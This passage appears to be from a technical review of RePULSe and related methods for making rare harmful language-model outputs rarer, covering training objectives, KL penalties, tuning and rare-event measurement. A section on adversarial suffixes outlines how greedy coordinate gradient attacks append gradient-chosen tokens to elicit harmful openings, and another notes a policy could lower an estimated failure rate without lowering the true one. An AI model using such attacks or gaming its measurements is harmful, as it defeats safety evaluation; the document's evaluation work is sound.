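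### Pairs from the current policy

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced DPO's fixed dataset with pairs generated during training. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model writes two answers at each step, another language model picks the better one, and the trainer applies the DPO loss to that pair. Iterative DPO instead works in rounds, generating and labelling a whole dataset with the latest model before training on it. The trained model can also label the answers itself, as in the self-rewarding models that *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) mentions.

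Online DPO inherits the main weakness of policy gradient. In the two-output model, a pair teaches the policy something only if it contains one good and one bad output, which happens with probability 2p(1−p). The decay is then

dp/dt = −2κ · S(−m) · p²(1−p)²

This is the policy-gradient equation from the first section multiplied by 2κ · S(−m). A higher learning rate can make up for the small κ, but p still falls no faster than 1/t, because the policy has to sample the bad output before it can be rejected.

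| Method | Source of bad outputs | What the push depends on | Where the reference model enters | Raising tied to lowering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs | How the pair's odds have changed | Weight of each pair | Yes |
| Online DPO | Pairs from the current policy | How the pair's odds have changed | Weight of each pair | Yes |
| NPO | Fixed set | How the output's probability has changed | Weight of each output | Nothing is raised |
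| KTO | Fixed labelled answers | Distance from a shared reference point | Weight of each answer | No |
| RePULSe | Trained proposal | Reward and importance weight | KL penalty on policy samples | No |

### Failures missing from the data

Zhao and colleagues' objection to fixed datasets applies to DPO, because a preference dataset made of ordinary samples will usually miss rare failures. A dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 200,000 answers, so a failure that occurs once in a million samples has only about an 18% chance of appearing in it.

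The DPO loss does not directly constrain bad outputs that are missing from the preference data. Suppose the data contain a polite reply preferred to a curt one, and the assistant can also write an insult. One policy gives the polite, curt and insulting replies probabilities of 90%, 0.9% and 9.1%, and another gives them 10%, 0.1% and 89.9%. Both policies make the polite reply 100 times as likely as the curt one, so they have the same loss, although the second produces the insult about 90% of the time. Training would not normally lead to the second policy. If each reply has a separate logit, DPO leaves the insult's logit unchanged, and the insult becomes somewhat rarer as the polite reply becomes more likely. In a real model, the change in the insult's probability depends on how the model generalises from the replies in the data.

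The usual reply is that sampling pairs during training reduces the problem, and online training does tend to give better results. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared training on fresh pairs with training on fixed ones. Both used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, on four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more comparisons, as judged by a larger model that stood in for human preferences.

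Their next experiment is evidence against better coverage as the explanation for the online model's advantage. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them as a fixed dataset. The new model had exactly the same coverage as the online one, yet it did little better than a model trained on the original fixed data. General chat may be an exception, because shuffled data came much closer to the online result there. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. A fixed dataset of answers from a model close to the starting policy helped, but answers from a highly trained policy didn't help much.

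The timing of a training example therefore seems to matter, as well as whether the policy trains on it at all. This supports RePULSe's choice of a target that changes with the current policy. The evidence is weaker for rare failures, because Tang and colleagues measured win rates over 2,048 prompts, and a failure that occurs once in a million outputs would hardly affect those rates.

Fresh pairs keep the data up to date and catch new failures once these become reasonably common, but they do not make rare failures easier to find. If the policy writes an insult once in a million outputs, about one pair in 500,000 contains one. Choosing pairs more cleverly helps the policy learn more from each label. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) reports that, on a summarisation task, active exploration reached the same win rates as ordinary online DPO with fewer preference labels. That method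 was not designed to find the answers with very low rewards that suppression needs.

A learned proposal could also supply failures to DPO. The trainer could take the preferred answer from the policy and the rejected one from the proposal, combining DPO's strong initial push with a steady supply of failures. Any opening the two answers share would still cancel. This is a conjecture, and the available comparisons do not test it. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports an advantage over online preference methods and online reinforcement learning, but its method trains on answers from the current policy, as do Xu and colleagues' methods. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments use a learned proposal, but they compare RePULSe with PPO and variants of REINFORCE, not with DPO, NPO or KTO. None of these studies shows how a learned proposal would fare against online DPO given the same number of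 samples.

### Unlearning

NPO comes from machine unlearning, where most methods combine a term that lowers the probability of the forget set with one that preserves the model's behaviour on everything else, the retain set. In RePULSe, the suppression term corresponds to the first, and the policy-gradient term with its KL penalty corresponds to the second.

The retain loss can also improve forgetting. On TOFU's 10% task, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that forgetting improved as they raised the retain loss's weight from 0 to 2, but was worse at 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes specific facts. A suppression method might benefit in the same way if the policy-gradient term keeps replies fluent while the suppression term removes their harmful content.

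The largest difference is that unlearning starts from a known forget set, whereas nobody can list in advance every insult an assistant might write. Zhao and colleagues therefore attribute their method's novelty to the target distribution and the learned proposal rather than the loss.

The two problems also call for different stopping points. Unlearning aims to match a model that never saw the forget set, and that model would still give the forgotten text some probability. Pushing the probability far below that level makes the match worse, as log-probability descent did on TOFU. An insult has no such level, because a lower probability is always at least slightly better by the reward model's standard.

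## Setting the weight, the KL penalty and the sampling budget

How far log-probability descent changes the policy depends mainly on the suppression weight α, the tilt strength β, the KL coefficient κ and the number of samples per update.

### One training step

RePULSe repeats these steps for each batch of prompts:

1. The proposal writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. The reward model scores these outputs, and the policy computes their probabilities in a single pass over the finished text.
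3. The trainer updates the proposal once, by contrastive twist learning.
4. The trainer reuses the same outputs, with their importance weights, to compute the suppression term.
5. The policy writes its own outputs for the same prompts. The trainer scores them, deducts the KL penalty and computes the policy-gradient term.
6. The trainer multiplies the suppression term by α, combines the two terms and updates the policy.

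The weights in step 4 should use the proposal's probabilities from before the update in step 3, because that version generated the outputs.

The table shows how many units of ∇log p each kind of reply contributes at α = 0.1, ignoring the KL penalty. It uses the earlier group of five samples from the proposal, in which the insult received 93.5% of the weight, and five hypothetical samples from the policy, of which four are clear replies that score 4 and one is a useless reply that scores 0.

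| Reply | Policy-gradient term | Suppression term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | +0.8 | −0.004 | +0.796 |
| Useless | −0.8 | −0.002 | −0.802 |
| Insulting | 0 | −0.094 | −0.094 |

The update lowers the probability of the insult even though the policy did not generate it. Because the importance weights sum to one, the suppression term always contributes a total of α units per prompt, whatever the rewards are.

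### The cost of a second batch

RePULSe takes roughly twice as much computing time per update as ordinary training, which needs only the samples from the policy. Most of the extra time goes on generating text. *OpenRLHF*, which describes the open-source training framework that Zhao and colleagues used, lists slow generation as a common problem in such frameworks.

In the SmolLM experiments, each RePULSe update used 250 outputs from the proposal and 250 from the policy. A budget of 400,000 outputs therefore allows 800 RePULSe updates or 1,600 ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods at equal sampling budgets, so RePULSe had half as many policy updates.

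Losing half the updates makes little difference once the policy has almost stopped improving, but it can hurt results a lot before then. With lower KL penalties, which make training converge more slowly, RePULSe fell far behind ordinary training that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake ordinary training if both run for long enough, but they lacked the computing power to check.

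The proposal model also takes up memory, because it is a full language model in training and the Adam optimiser stores two running averages for each of its parameters. PPO's critic has a similar memory requirement.

The algorithm allows several proposal updates for each policy update, which might help if the proposal lags behind a fast-changing policy. Each extra update needs a fresh batch, so two per policy update would take about three times the compute of ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues used only one. They left open how best to divide a batch between prompts and outputs per prompt, but both contrastive twist learning and the leave-one-out baseline need at least two outputs per prompt.

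### Reported settings

| | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama, one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts × outputs, for each model | 50 × 5 | 20 × 4 |
| Policy updates per pass over the 20,000 prompts | 400 | 1,000 |
| Policy learning rate | 3 × 10^−5 | 1 × 10^−7 or 3 × 10^−7 |
| Proposal learning rate | 1 × 10^−5 to 3 × 10^−5 | 3 × 10^−7 |
| KL coefficient κ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training time per run | About 2 GPU hours | About 16 GPU hours |

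Zhao and colleagues tried values of α from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. The best β was usually between 5 and 30. They searched coarsely, changing a setting by a factor of about three at a time and stopping when results got worse. They did three to five runs per combination. They kept the learning rates constant during training and barely tuned Adam's other settings. The values are therefore reasonable starting points, but a finer search could well find better ones.

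In both of these experiments, the proposal's learning rate was close to the policy's. In the toy experiment with two-token outputs, the proposal's learning rate was 3 × 10^−4, three to ten times the policy's (1 × 10^−4 or 3 × 10^−5).

The values of α, β and κ depend on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, the policy-gradient term becomes ten times as large, but the suppression term still adds up to α. Keeping the two terms in balance then requires multiplying α and κ by 10 and dividing β by 10. This makes the whole gradient ten times as large, which makes almost no difference under Adam. By this rule, the reported α of 0.1 to 0.2, for rewards that mostly span 10 to 20 points, corresponds to roughly 0.005 to 0.02 for rewards between 0 and 1.

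Zhao and colleagues chose KL coefficients that were high by current standards so that training could get close to convergence with limited computing power. The *Paper Index* in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL training library lists a coefficient of 0.001 in its example settings for GRPO, which come from DeepSeek-R1. If rewards in that setup range from 0 to 1, its penalty is about 20 to 100 times weaker than RePULSe's relative to the spread of the rewards.

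### Why a KL penalty forces a trade-off

Zhao and colleagues give an informal proof that, with a KL penalty, reducing bad outputs must eventually lower the average return. The policy with the highest expected return has the form p₀ · exp(r/κ)/Z, as in the derivation of DPO. Every factor is positive wherever p₀ is, so this policy still gives some probability to every bad output that the reference model could produce. A policy that gives bad outputs less probability than this one must have a lower expected return, since otherwise it would be the best policy.

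By the same formula, the return-maximising policy's odds of producing a bad output rather than a good one are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(−reward gap/κ). Suppose the reference model writes an insult once in 1,000 replies, and the insult scores 10 points below the only alternative. The return-maximising policy still writes the insult about once in 2,700 replies at κ = 10, once in 150,000 at κ = 2, and twice in 10^25 at κ = 0.2.

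Policy gradient stops lowering the insult's probability at that level. Substituting the best policy into the definition of the return gives κ · log Z for every output, so all the advantages are zero. The insult's low reward is exactly offset by how much rarer it has become than under the reference model. If it becomes rarer still, its return rises above the average, and policy gradient raises its probability again whenever the policy samples it.

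The unavoidable loss can be very small, though. Zhao and colleagues show that a policy's expected return falls short of the maximum by κ times its KL divergence from the best policy. If the best policy produces bad outputs with probability ε, removing them all and rescaling the probabilities of the others lowers the expected return by −κ · log(1 − ε), which is about κε. For the insult at κ = 2, the loss is about 0.00001 points.

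The trade-off also begins only once bad outputs are rarer than under the best policy. Policy gradient removes rare outputs slowly, so a policy can reach nearly the maximum return while its bad outputs are still far more common than under the best policy. Suppressing them can then raise the return slightly. A large fall in return during training therefore probably has another cause, such as damage to good outputs.

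### What happens when α is too high or too low

Zhao and colleagues found that setting α too high lowered the average return too much, while setting it too low limited the reduction in bad outputs. They do not explain why too high an α lowers the return. One plausible cause is prompts on which every reply is acceptable.

The table shows where training settles for the earlier prompt, whose two replies score 5 and 4, if the samples represent σ perfectly. In this example, the reference model is equally likely to write either reply, κ is 2, β is 5 and each reply has its own logit.

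| α | Share of the reply that scores 4 | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 34.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 30.6% | 0.02 |
| 1 | Almost 0% | 0.95 |

The damage is slight at α = 0.2 and severe at α = 1. The KL penalty acts through the policy's own samples, so its effect on a reply weakens as that reply becomes rare. Above an α of about 0.39 in this example, the penalty can no longer balance the suppression, and an acceptable reply disappears. This threshold depends on the rewards, κ and β. At β = 1, σ divides its weight more evenly between the replies, and even α = 1 leaves the weaker reply with a 25% share.

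The same calculation shows that the KL penalty does almost nothing to protect a rare bad output from suppression. The insult has a probability of one in 150,000 under the return-maximising policy at κ = 2. With a perfect supply of insults, the penalty could balance the suppression only if α were below about 0.000005. At any useful α, the insult's probability keeps falling until the sampler stops supplying it. The main problem with setting α too low is therefore that suppression is slow. In the earlier two-output model without a KL penalty, each tenfold reduction takes about 23 time units at α = 0.1 but about 770 at α = 0.003, which may be longer than the training run.

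Research on off-policy training also suggests keeping α modest. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) varied the baseline, which on average amounts to varying the weight of log-probability descent, and found that off-policy training works better when it emphasises high-reward samples. The evidence is indirect, because RePULSe already learns from good outputs through its policy-gradient term, and its off-policy samples come from a model trained to write bad ones.

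### Variations that did not help

Zhao and colleagues tried several changes to the basic method in preliminary experiments, and none improved the trade-off between average return and bad outputs.

When α was raised or lowered during training in the toy experiment with a KL coefficient of 10, the trained policy's behaviour depended almost entirely on the final value of α, unless early values had already ruined the policy. Increasing α gradually might still protect a policy that would collapse if training started at the full weight.

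Changing β during training did not help either. The paper suggests that this has much the same effect as changing the proposal's learning rate, since a proposal that learns slowly also stays closer to the policy early in training, as it would with a low β.

They also subtracted a penalty for low rewards in the policy-gradient term while keeping the suppression term. They describe this as double counting, since the suppression term already amounts to such a penalty on average, and the extra penalty doesn't help find rare outputs.

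### A tuning procedure

The results above suggest tuning κ first, then β, then α, but nobody has tested this order against a joint search.

κ is best tuned first, using ordinary reinforcement learning (α = 0), because it is part of the definition of the return, so average returns at different values of κ are not comparable. Of a few values tried, the one to keep is the lowest at which the outputs stay fluent and varied and do not exploit flaws in the reward model. These runs also provide a policy learning rate and show how much the policy improves in the second half of training. If it still improves a lot, RePULSe's extra samples may not be worth the compute yet.

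The next step is to choose β by trying several values and reading the outputs that get the most weight under each. This requires a large sample of outputs from the trained policy for a few dozen prompts, including some prompts known to produce bad replies, and the self-normalised importance weights of those outputs at each value. β is too low if most of the weight falls on good replies even though the sample contains bad ones, and too high if one output takes nearly all the weight while other bad replies get none.

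For this check, it helps to compute one divided by the sum of the squared weights, which estimates how many outputs effectively count. This number is 3.4 for the proposal's five samples in the earlier example, and it approaches 1 when a single output dominates. The same check on samples from the proposal, with the ratio p/q included in the weights, shows whether the proposal is following its target. The proposal's learning rate can start equal to the policy's and be raised if the proposal lags behind its target.

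The final step is to sweep α by factors of about three, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for rewards on a scale similar to those in the experiments. This involves plotting the average return against the rate of bad outputs on held-out prompts for each value, then trying values between the best ones. The final α seems to matter most, so runs with different values could start from the same partly trained policy and proposal to save computing time. That shortcut relies on a result from the toy experiment, so the chosen value is worth checking with a full run.

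With three values of κ, five of α and three runs of each, the procedure takes 24 runs, or about 384 GPU hours at the Llama experiment's 16 hours per run. A full grid that also included three values of β would take 135 runs and about 2,160 GPU hours. The smaller search can miss good combinations because a higher β makes a given α more damaging. Repeating the best run with β halved and doubled, three times each, would take another 96 GPU hours and catch the most obvious misses.

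## Measuring whether bad outputs became rarer

Tuning α and β requires measuring how often the model produces bad outputs, which gets harder as training makes them rarer. Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe in three experiments. In the smallest, they could calculate the rate exactly. In the other two, they counted low-scoring outputs among 10,000 to 50,000 sampled per training run. That is enough to measure failures that occur once in a thousand outputs, but far too few for failures that occur once in a million.

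### The three experiments

| | DistilGPT2 | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest output | 2 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward model | Toxicity classifier | DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
| Training prompts | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| What counts as bad | Any of 19 listed tokens | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
| Measurement | Exact calculation | 5 outputs on each of 10,000 held-out prompts | 4 outputs on each of 2,500 held-out prompts |
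| Seeds | 3, in the version with a KL penalty | 10 | 5 |

Each seed is a separate training run with its own random choices. The held-out prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, but the policy never trained on them.

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with four baselines. Two are ordinary training with PPO and with leave-one-out REINFORCE, which performed about equally well. The third is REINFORCE with the transformed reward described earlier, which subtracts α · exp(−β · r(s)). They tried α from 0.1 to 10 and usually got the best results between 0.3 and 3. The fourth is RePULSe without a learned proposal. This version reweights samples from the policy itself, so comparing it with the full method shows how much the learned proposal contributes.

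In the smallest experiment, DistilGPT2 had to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A bad output is one that contains any token from a list made up mostly of swear words. With outputs this short, the total probability of a bad output is

P(first token is bad) + sum over harmless first tokens v of [ p(v) · P(second token is bad, given v) ]

This takes about 50,000 next-token calculations, one for each possible first token. Allowing a third token would raise that to about 2.5 billion.

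PPO and REINFORCE lowered the probability of bad outputs quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. The two-output model in the first section predicts this pattern. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 or 1 made essentially no difference. At a coefficient of 10, RePULSe produced fewer bad outputs than the transformed reward at a similar average return.

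This is the only one of the three experiments that can measure very small probabilities, but it covers a single prompt, and without a KL penalty the trained policy only repeated a neutral noun. The experiment's word list has the advantage of being independent of the classifier that supplied the reward, but it is narrower than what the classifier scores as toxic. Near the end of training, the proposal's typical outputs contained a milder vulgar word that is not on the list, so the calculation would not have counted them as bad.

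### The trade-off with average return

A low rate of bad outputs is not enough, because an assistant that refused every request would rarely insult anyone. For the two larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues therefore plotted the rate of bad outputs against average return, with one point for each combination of settings. A method's Pareto frontier connects the points that no other point of the same method beats on both measures.

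Suppose three runs of one method have average returns of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, with bad-output rates of 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The third run is not on the frontier, because the second has both a higher return and fewer bad outputs. The choice between the first two depends on how much average return a developer would give up for fewer bad outputs. A system could also match any point on the line between them by picking one of the two policies at random for each reply, with suitable odds. One method improves on another if its frontier has a lower bad-output rate at the same return.

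With Llama, RePULSe had a better frontier than the baselines. With SmolLM, its frontier was better only at lower rates of bad outputs. The advantage unsurprisingly disappears at higher rates, because RePULSe with a very small α is close to ordinary training with half as many policy updates.

The paper plots these results without tabulating the values, but a second measurement suggests how common bad outputs were. Zhao and colleagues also computed CVaR, the average return of the worst outputs. They chose the fraction of outputs to average so that those outputs scored about as low as the ones they counted as bad. This fraction was 0.01% for SmolLM and 0.3% for Llama, so the policies probably produced very roughly one bad output in 10,000 and three in 1,000, respectively. Unlike a simple count, CVaR also reflects how bad the worst outputs are. It led to similar conclusions, although with SmolLM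 the improvement appeared at higher values of β.

These rates also depend on the choice of prompts. The adversarial prompts came from ALERT, a safety benchmark, and the ordinary ones came from a collection the OpenRLHF developers assembled. The plots combine results from both, so they don't show whether RePULSe made bad outputs rarer on ordinary prompts. For example, if half the prompts were adversarial and produced all the bad outputs, an overall rate of 0.3% would mean 0.6% on adversarial prompts and zero on the rest.

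### Results at equal cost

Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same sampling budget of 400,000 outputs with SmolLM and 320,000 with Llama. This allowed two passes over the training prompts with RePULSe and four with the baselines. They also compared the methods after two passes each, which equalises the number of policy updates but doesn't account for the extra computation the proposal requires.

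| KL penalty | Passes, RePULSe | Passes, baselines | RePULSe's trade-off compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main experiments | 2 | 4 | Better, though with SmolLM only at lower rates of bad outputs |
| As in the main experiments | 2 | 2 | Better by a wider margin |
| Weaker | 2 | 4 | Much worse |
| Weaker | 2 | 2 | Can still be better |

In the main experiments, the baselines improved only modestly in their third and fourth passes, so RePULSe lost little by using half its budget on the proposal. With weaker KL penalties, the baselines' extra updates helped more than the suppression term did. The expectation that RePULSe would eventually overtake the baselines with weaker penalties too is based on the experiment with two-token outputs, where it overtook them without any KL penalty.

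The unfavourable comparison may be more relevant to developers who use weak KL penalties or none, at least while the policy is still improving quickly. The results support devoting resources to a proposal late in training, once further ordinary updates no longer help much.

Noise also makes frontiers look slightly better than they are, because a combination of settings can end up on the frontier by luck. This is more likely to happen for a method with more combinations. The effect is probably small compared with a wide gap between frontiers, but it could matter where two frontiers are very close together.

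### Resistance to adversarial suffixes

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained policies with greedy coordinate gradient, an automated method that adds a string of tokens to the end of a prompt. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to find a replacement token that makes a chosen harmful opening more likely. For each of ten held-out prompts, which asked for different kinds of harmful content, they ran 250 steps on a ten-token suffix and then drew 1,000 outputs from the policy. They counted the attack as a success if at least one output scored below the threshold η.

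With SmolLM, RePULSe had a better trade-off between average return and attack success than the baselines. With Llama, attacks succeeded less often at higher values of α. Zhao and colleagues write that these results suggest some benefit, although they state more firmly in the abstract that RePULSe is more robust to attack.

An attack counts as successful if at least one of the 1,000 outputs is bad, which makes the test sensitive to only a narrow range of rates. If an attacked prompt leads to a bad output 1% of the time, the attack will almost certainly succeed. At 0.3% it still succeeds 95% of the time, and at 0.01% it succeeds about 10% of the time. Reducing the rate of bad outputs from 1% to 0.3% would therefore barely change the attack success rate, while reducing it from 0.3% to 0.01% would change it greatly.

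Ten prompts are also too few to show how well the policy would resist attacks on other requests. Even if all ten attacks failed, the true success rate on similar prompts could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Using more seeds averages out differences between training runs but does not reduce the error from testing so few prompts. The test also covers only one kind of attack.

### How small a rate the samples can measure

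Counting bad outputs gives a precise rate only if the sample contains enough of them. At the rough rates above, one SmolLM seed would produce about 5 bad outputs in 50,000, and one Llama seed about 30 in 10,000. The standard deviation of such a count is about its square root, which is 45% of the count for SmolLM and 18% for Llama. Averaging over all the seeds reduces these to about 14% and 8%, small enough to detect a halving of the rate.

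The real uncertainty is larger because bad outputs tend to occur on the same prompts. With four outputs per prompt, 30 bad outputs could come from as few as eight of the 2,500 prompts, and a different set of prompts might contain many more or fewer difficult ones. If all the methods were tested on the same held-out prompts, this uncertainty affects the comparison between them less than it affects each method's rate.

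The rate of bad outputs can be fairly high even when a sample contains none. The table shows the highest rate at which a sample would contain no bad outputs at least 5% of the time, assuming outputs are independent. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least one bad output if the true rate is one in a million.

| Outputs checked | Equivalent to | Highest rate consistent with none | Chance of seeing one |
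|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One Llama seed | 300 in a million | 1% |
| 50,000 | One SmolLM seed, or all five Llama seeds | 60 in a million | 5% |
| 500,000 | All ten SmolLM seeds | 6 in a million | 39% |
| 3,000,000 | | 1 in a million | 95% |

Zero bad outputs from a single Llama run would thus be consistent with a rate of about 3 in 10,000. Pooling the seeds gives a tighter limit, but only on the average rate across several policies, and a developer would deploy just one. The larger experiments therefore can't test RePULSe on the one-in-a-million failures that motivate it. They show an improvement for failures hundreds or thousands of times as common, and the support for extending that result to rarer failures comes from theory and the experiment with two-token outputs.

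The samples contain even less information about individual prompts. If a prompt produces a bad output 10% of the time, four samples from it will contain no bad outputs about 66% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues computed error bars by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results with replacement. They chose this method because rates close to zero have a skewed distribution, which violates the assumptions of the usual intervals. But if no run contained a bad output, no resample would either, and the interval would have zero width. Bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow when there are few runs. If they resampled the five Llama runs, their intervals would typically be about 37% narrower than standard ones based on the t-distribution.

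The evaluation could have used more outputs for selected policies. The Llama training runs generated 320,000 outputs in about 16 GPU hours, so 3 million would take about 150 GPU hours at the same speed. Evaluation should be faster because it needs no parameter updates. Zhao and colleagues have released their code and data, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have independently replicated RePULSe or tested it on larger models.

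### Estimating smaller rates from a proposal

Importance sampling can estimate much smaller rates with the same number of outputs. The evaluator draws N outputs for a prompt from a proposal q that often produces bad ones, and computes

estimated rate = (1/N) · sum over the bad outputs of [ p(s | x) / q(s | x) ]

Good outputs add nothing to the sum but still count towards N. The evaluator can compute both probabilities exactly, so the weights don't need to sum to one as they do in training. The estimate equals the true rate on average, provided the proposal can produce every bad output the policy can. Averaging over prompts gives the overall rate.

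Suppose the policy insults a customer once in a million replies. Measuring that rate to within about 10% by counting takes about 100 insults, and so about 100 million replies. If half of a proposal's outputs are insults, all with the same ratio p/q, 100 replies are enough for the same precision. The ideal proposal is the threshold target from earlier. Every sample's p/q then equals the total probability of bad outputs, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Real proposals are less efficient, particularly for long outputs, where the ratios vary widely.

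The estimate is often too low when the proposal rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the policy also makes a false promise of a refund once in a million replies, so its true rate of bad outputs is 2 in a million. The proposal produces insults 50% of the time but false promises only once in 10,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, the possible results are approximately as follows.

| False promises in the sample | Chance | Estimated rate |
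|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 1 in a million |
| One | 9.0% | 11 in a million |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 21 in a million or higher |

The estimates average 2 in a million over all these cases, which is the true rate, but nine times out of ten the evaluator gets half that. The result looks precise in those cases because the sample contains about 500 insults with equal weights, which gives a standard error of only about 3%. Nothing in the sample indicates that a whole category is missing.

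*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this problem under-coverage, which can cause high variance or a collapse of the estimate even when the proposal produces rare events more often. For example, making the proposal produce insults 90% of the time would add bad outputs to the sample without improving the estimate for false promises. The paper instead looks for a proposal that raises the probability of every bad output by a similar factor, unlike the proposal in the example, which makes insults 500,000 times as likely as under the policy but false promises only 100 times as likely.

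Zhao and colleagues estimated the rates of bad outputs from the policy's own samples, not with the proposal that RePULSe trains. Reusing that proposal would be risky, because any failures it never finds during training would be neither suppressed nor measured later. Suppose training cuts insults to one in 100 million, but the proposal has never produced a false promise, and these remain at one in a million. The estimate would then be about a hundred times too low. An evaluation needs a proposal built separately, preferably by a different method.

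The steered models of Angell and colleagues could serve as a proposal distribution. Angell and colleagues also mixed in the original model, which makes the estimate correct on average, but a failure that the steered models rarely produce can still be missing from any sample of practical size. If two independently built proposals give very different estimates, the lower estimate has probably missed some failures. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, since both may have missed the same failures.

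An estimator can also be checked against direct counting where counting is feasible. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* does this with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, direct sampling put the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 in 100,000. The paper compares its own method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' estimator, allowing each 14,336 samples. With that many samples, ordinary sampling would have about a 16% chance of finding even one toxic story, and a direct count precise to within 10% takes about 8 million stories.

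Tests on larger models are harder to verify this way. The same paper also applies the estimators to harmful requests with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,024 samples each. Checking 8 million outputs from models of that size would take far more compute, and direct counting is impractical for a failure that occurs once in a billion outputs.

### Forecasting failures across many queries

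Importance sampling looks for rare outputs to a given prompt, but a deployed model also receives prompts that no evaluator has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues address this by extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a particular unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest such probability in a set of queries changes predictably as the set grows.

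As a simplified example, suppose the query most likely to produce the behaviour does so once in 100,000 samples in a set of 100 queries, once in 10,000 in a set of 1,000, and once in 1,000 in a set of 10,000. If that pattern continues, a set of 100,000 queries will include one that produces the behaviour about 1% of the time. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times more queries, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power.

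Forecasts of this kind would complement the average rates in the RePULSe experiments, because a policy can have a low average and still fail often on a few prompts. A developer could make one forecast before suppression and another afterwards. The second would need new measurements, because suppression might remove failures on most prompts but leave a few untouched, changing the pattern that the forecast extrapolates. The method also needs elicitation probabilities for individual queries, and measuring the smallest of these requires either very many samples or a reliable estimator.

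*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) also considers rare inputs, in small transformers. It compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to events too rare to appear in the sample. Both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate. The advantage of activation extrapolation is that it doesn't need to find an example of the failure. A trainer could try to minimise the estimated probability directly, whereas training on failures found by importance sampling is essentially standard adversarial training. But an estimate used as a training objective would no longer be an independent measurement, because the policy could learn to lower the estimate without lowering the true rate.

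Outside evaluators often cannot use the importance-sampling formula, because it requires the probability of each output and they see only the model's text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) concerns this setting. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) is about bounding the probability of unsafe behaviour. For a deployment decision, a valid upper bound would be more useful than an estimate that is correct on average but usually too low.

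## Suppressing wrong answers in reasoning training and its effect on exploration

Experiments on RePULSe are few and small. Much more evidence on suppression comes from reasoning training, where models learn to solve math or programming problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Wrong answers are common there, so the trainer can sample plenty of them from the policy and doesn't need a proposal. Suppressing those answers, without ever reinforcing a right one, can improve a model about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning while keeping its answers more varied. Later studies found that this result depends heavily on the model.

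### Two halves of one update

With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the expected reward is P(right) − P(wrong). Zhu and colleagues split the training loss into the two corresponding parts:

positive loss = −P(right)

negative loss = P(wrong)

Positive-sample reinforcement minimises only the first, so it trains only on right answers and raises their log-probability. Negative-sample reinforcement minimises only the second, so it trains only on wrong answers and lowers their log-probability. Both methods sample answers from the current policy.

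Since P(wrong) is 1 − P(right), the two losses differ only by a constant and have the same exact gradient. They behave differently because training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 45% of the time and by an equally good method B 45% of the time, and gets it wrong 10% of the time. The table shows how one sampled answer changes the logits of A, B and the wrong answer, assuming each has its own logit.

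| Sampled answer | Chance | Positives only (A, B, wrong) | Negatives only (A, B, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 45% | +0.55, −0.45, −0.10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Method B | 45% | −0.45, +0.55, −0.10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Wrong | 10% | 0, 0, 0 | +0.45, +0.45, −0.90 |
| Average | | +0.045, +0.045, −0.09 | +0.045, +0.045, −0.09 |

When a model trains only on correct samples, nearly every sample randomly shifts the balance between two correct methods, A and B, and over many updates chance can make one of them rare. If A and B are equally likely, training only on incorrect samples doesn't change the balance between them. Random sampling instead shifts the balance among wrong answers, where losing variety does no harm. Training only on correct samples also keeps reinforcing whichever right answer the model samples, even once it always answers correctly.

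Apart from step size, positive-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of −1, and negative-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of +1. This fits the earlier finding that policies trained with low baselines tend to lose entropy faster.

### Results with negatives alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each batch contained 1,024 problems with eight sampled answers per problem. They measured results with pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples.

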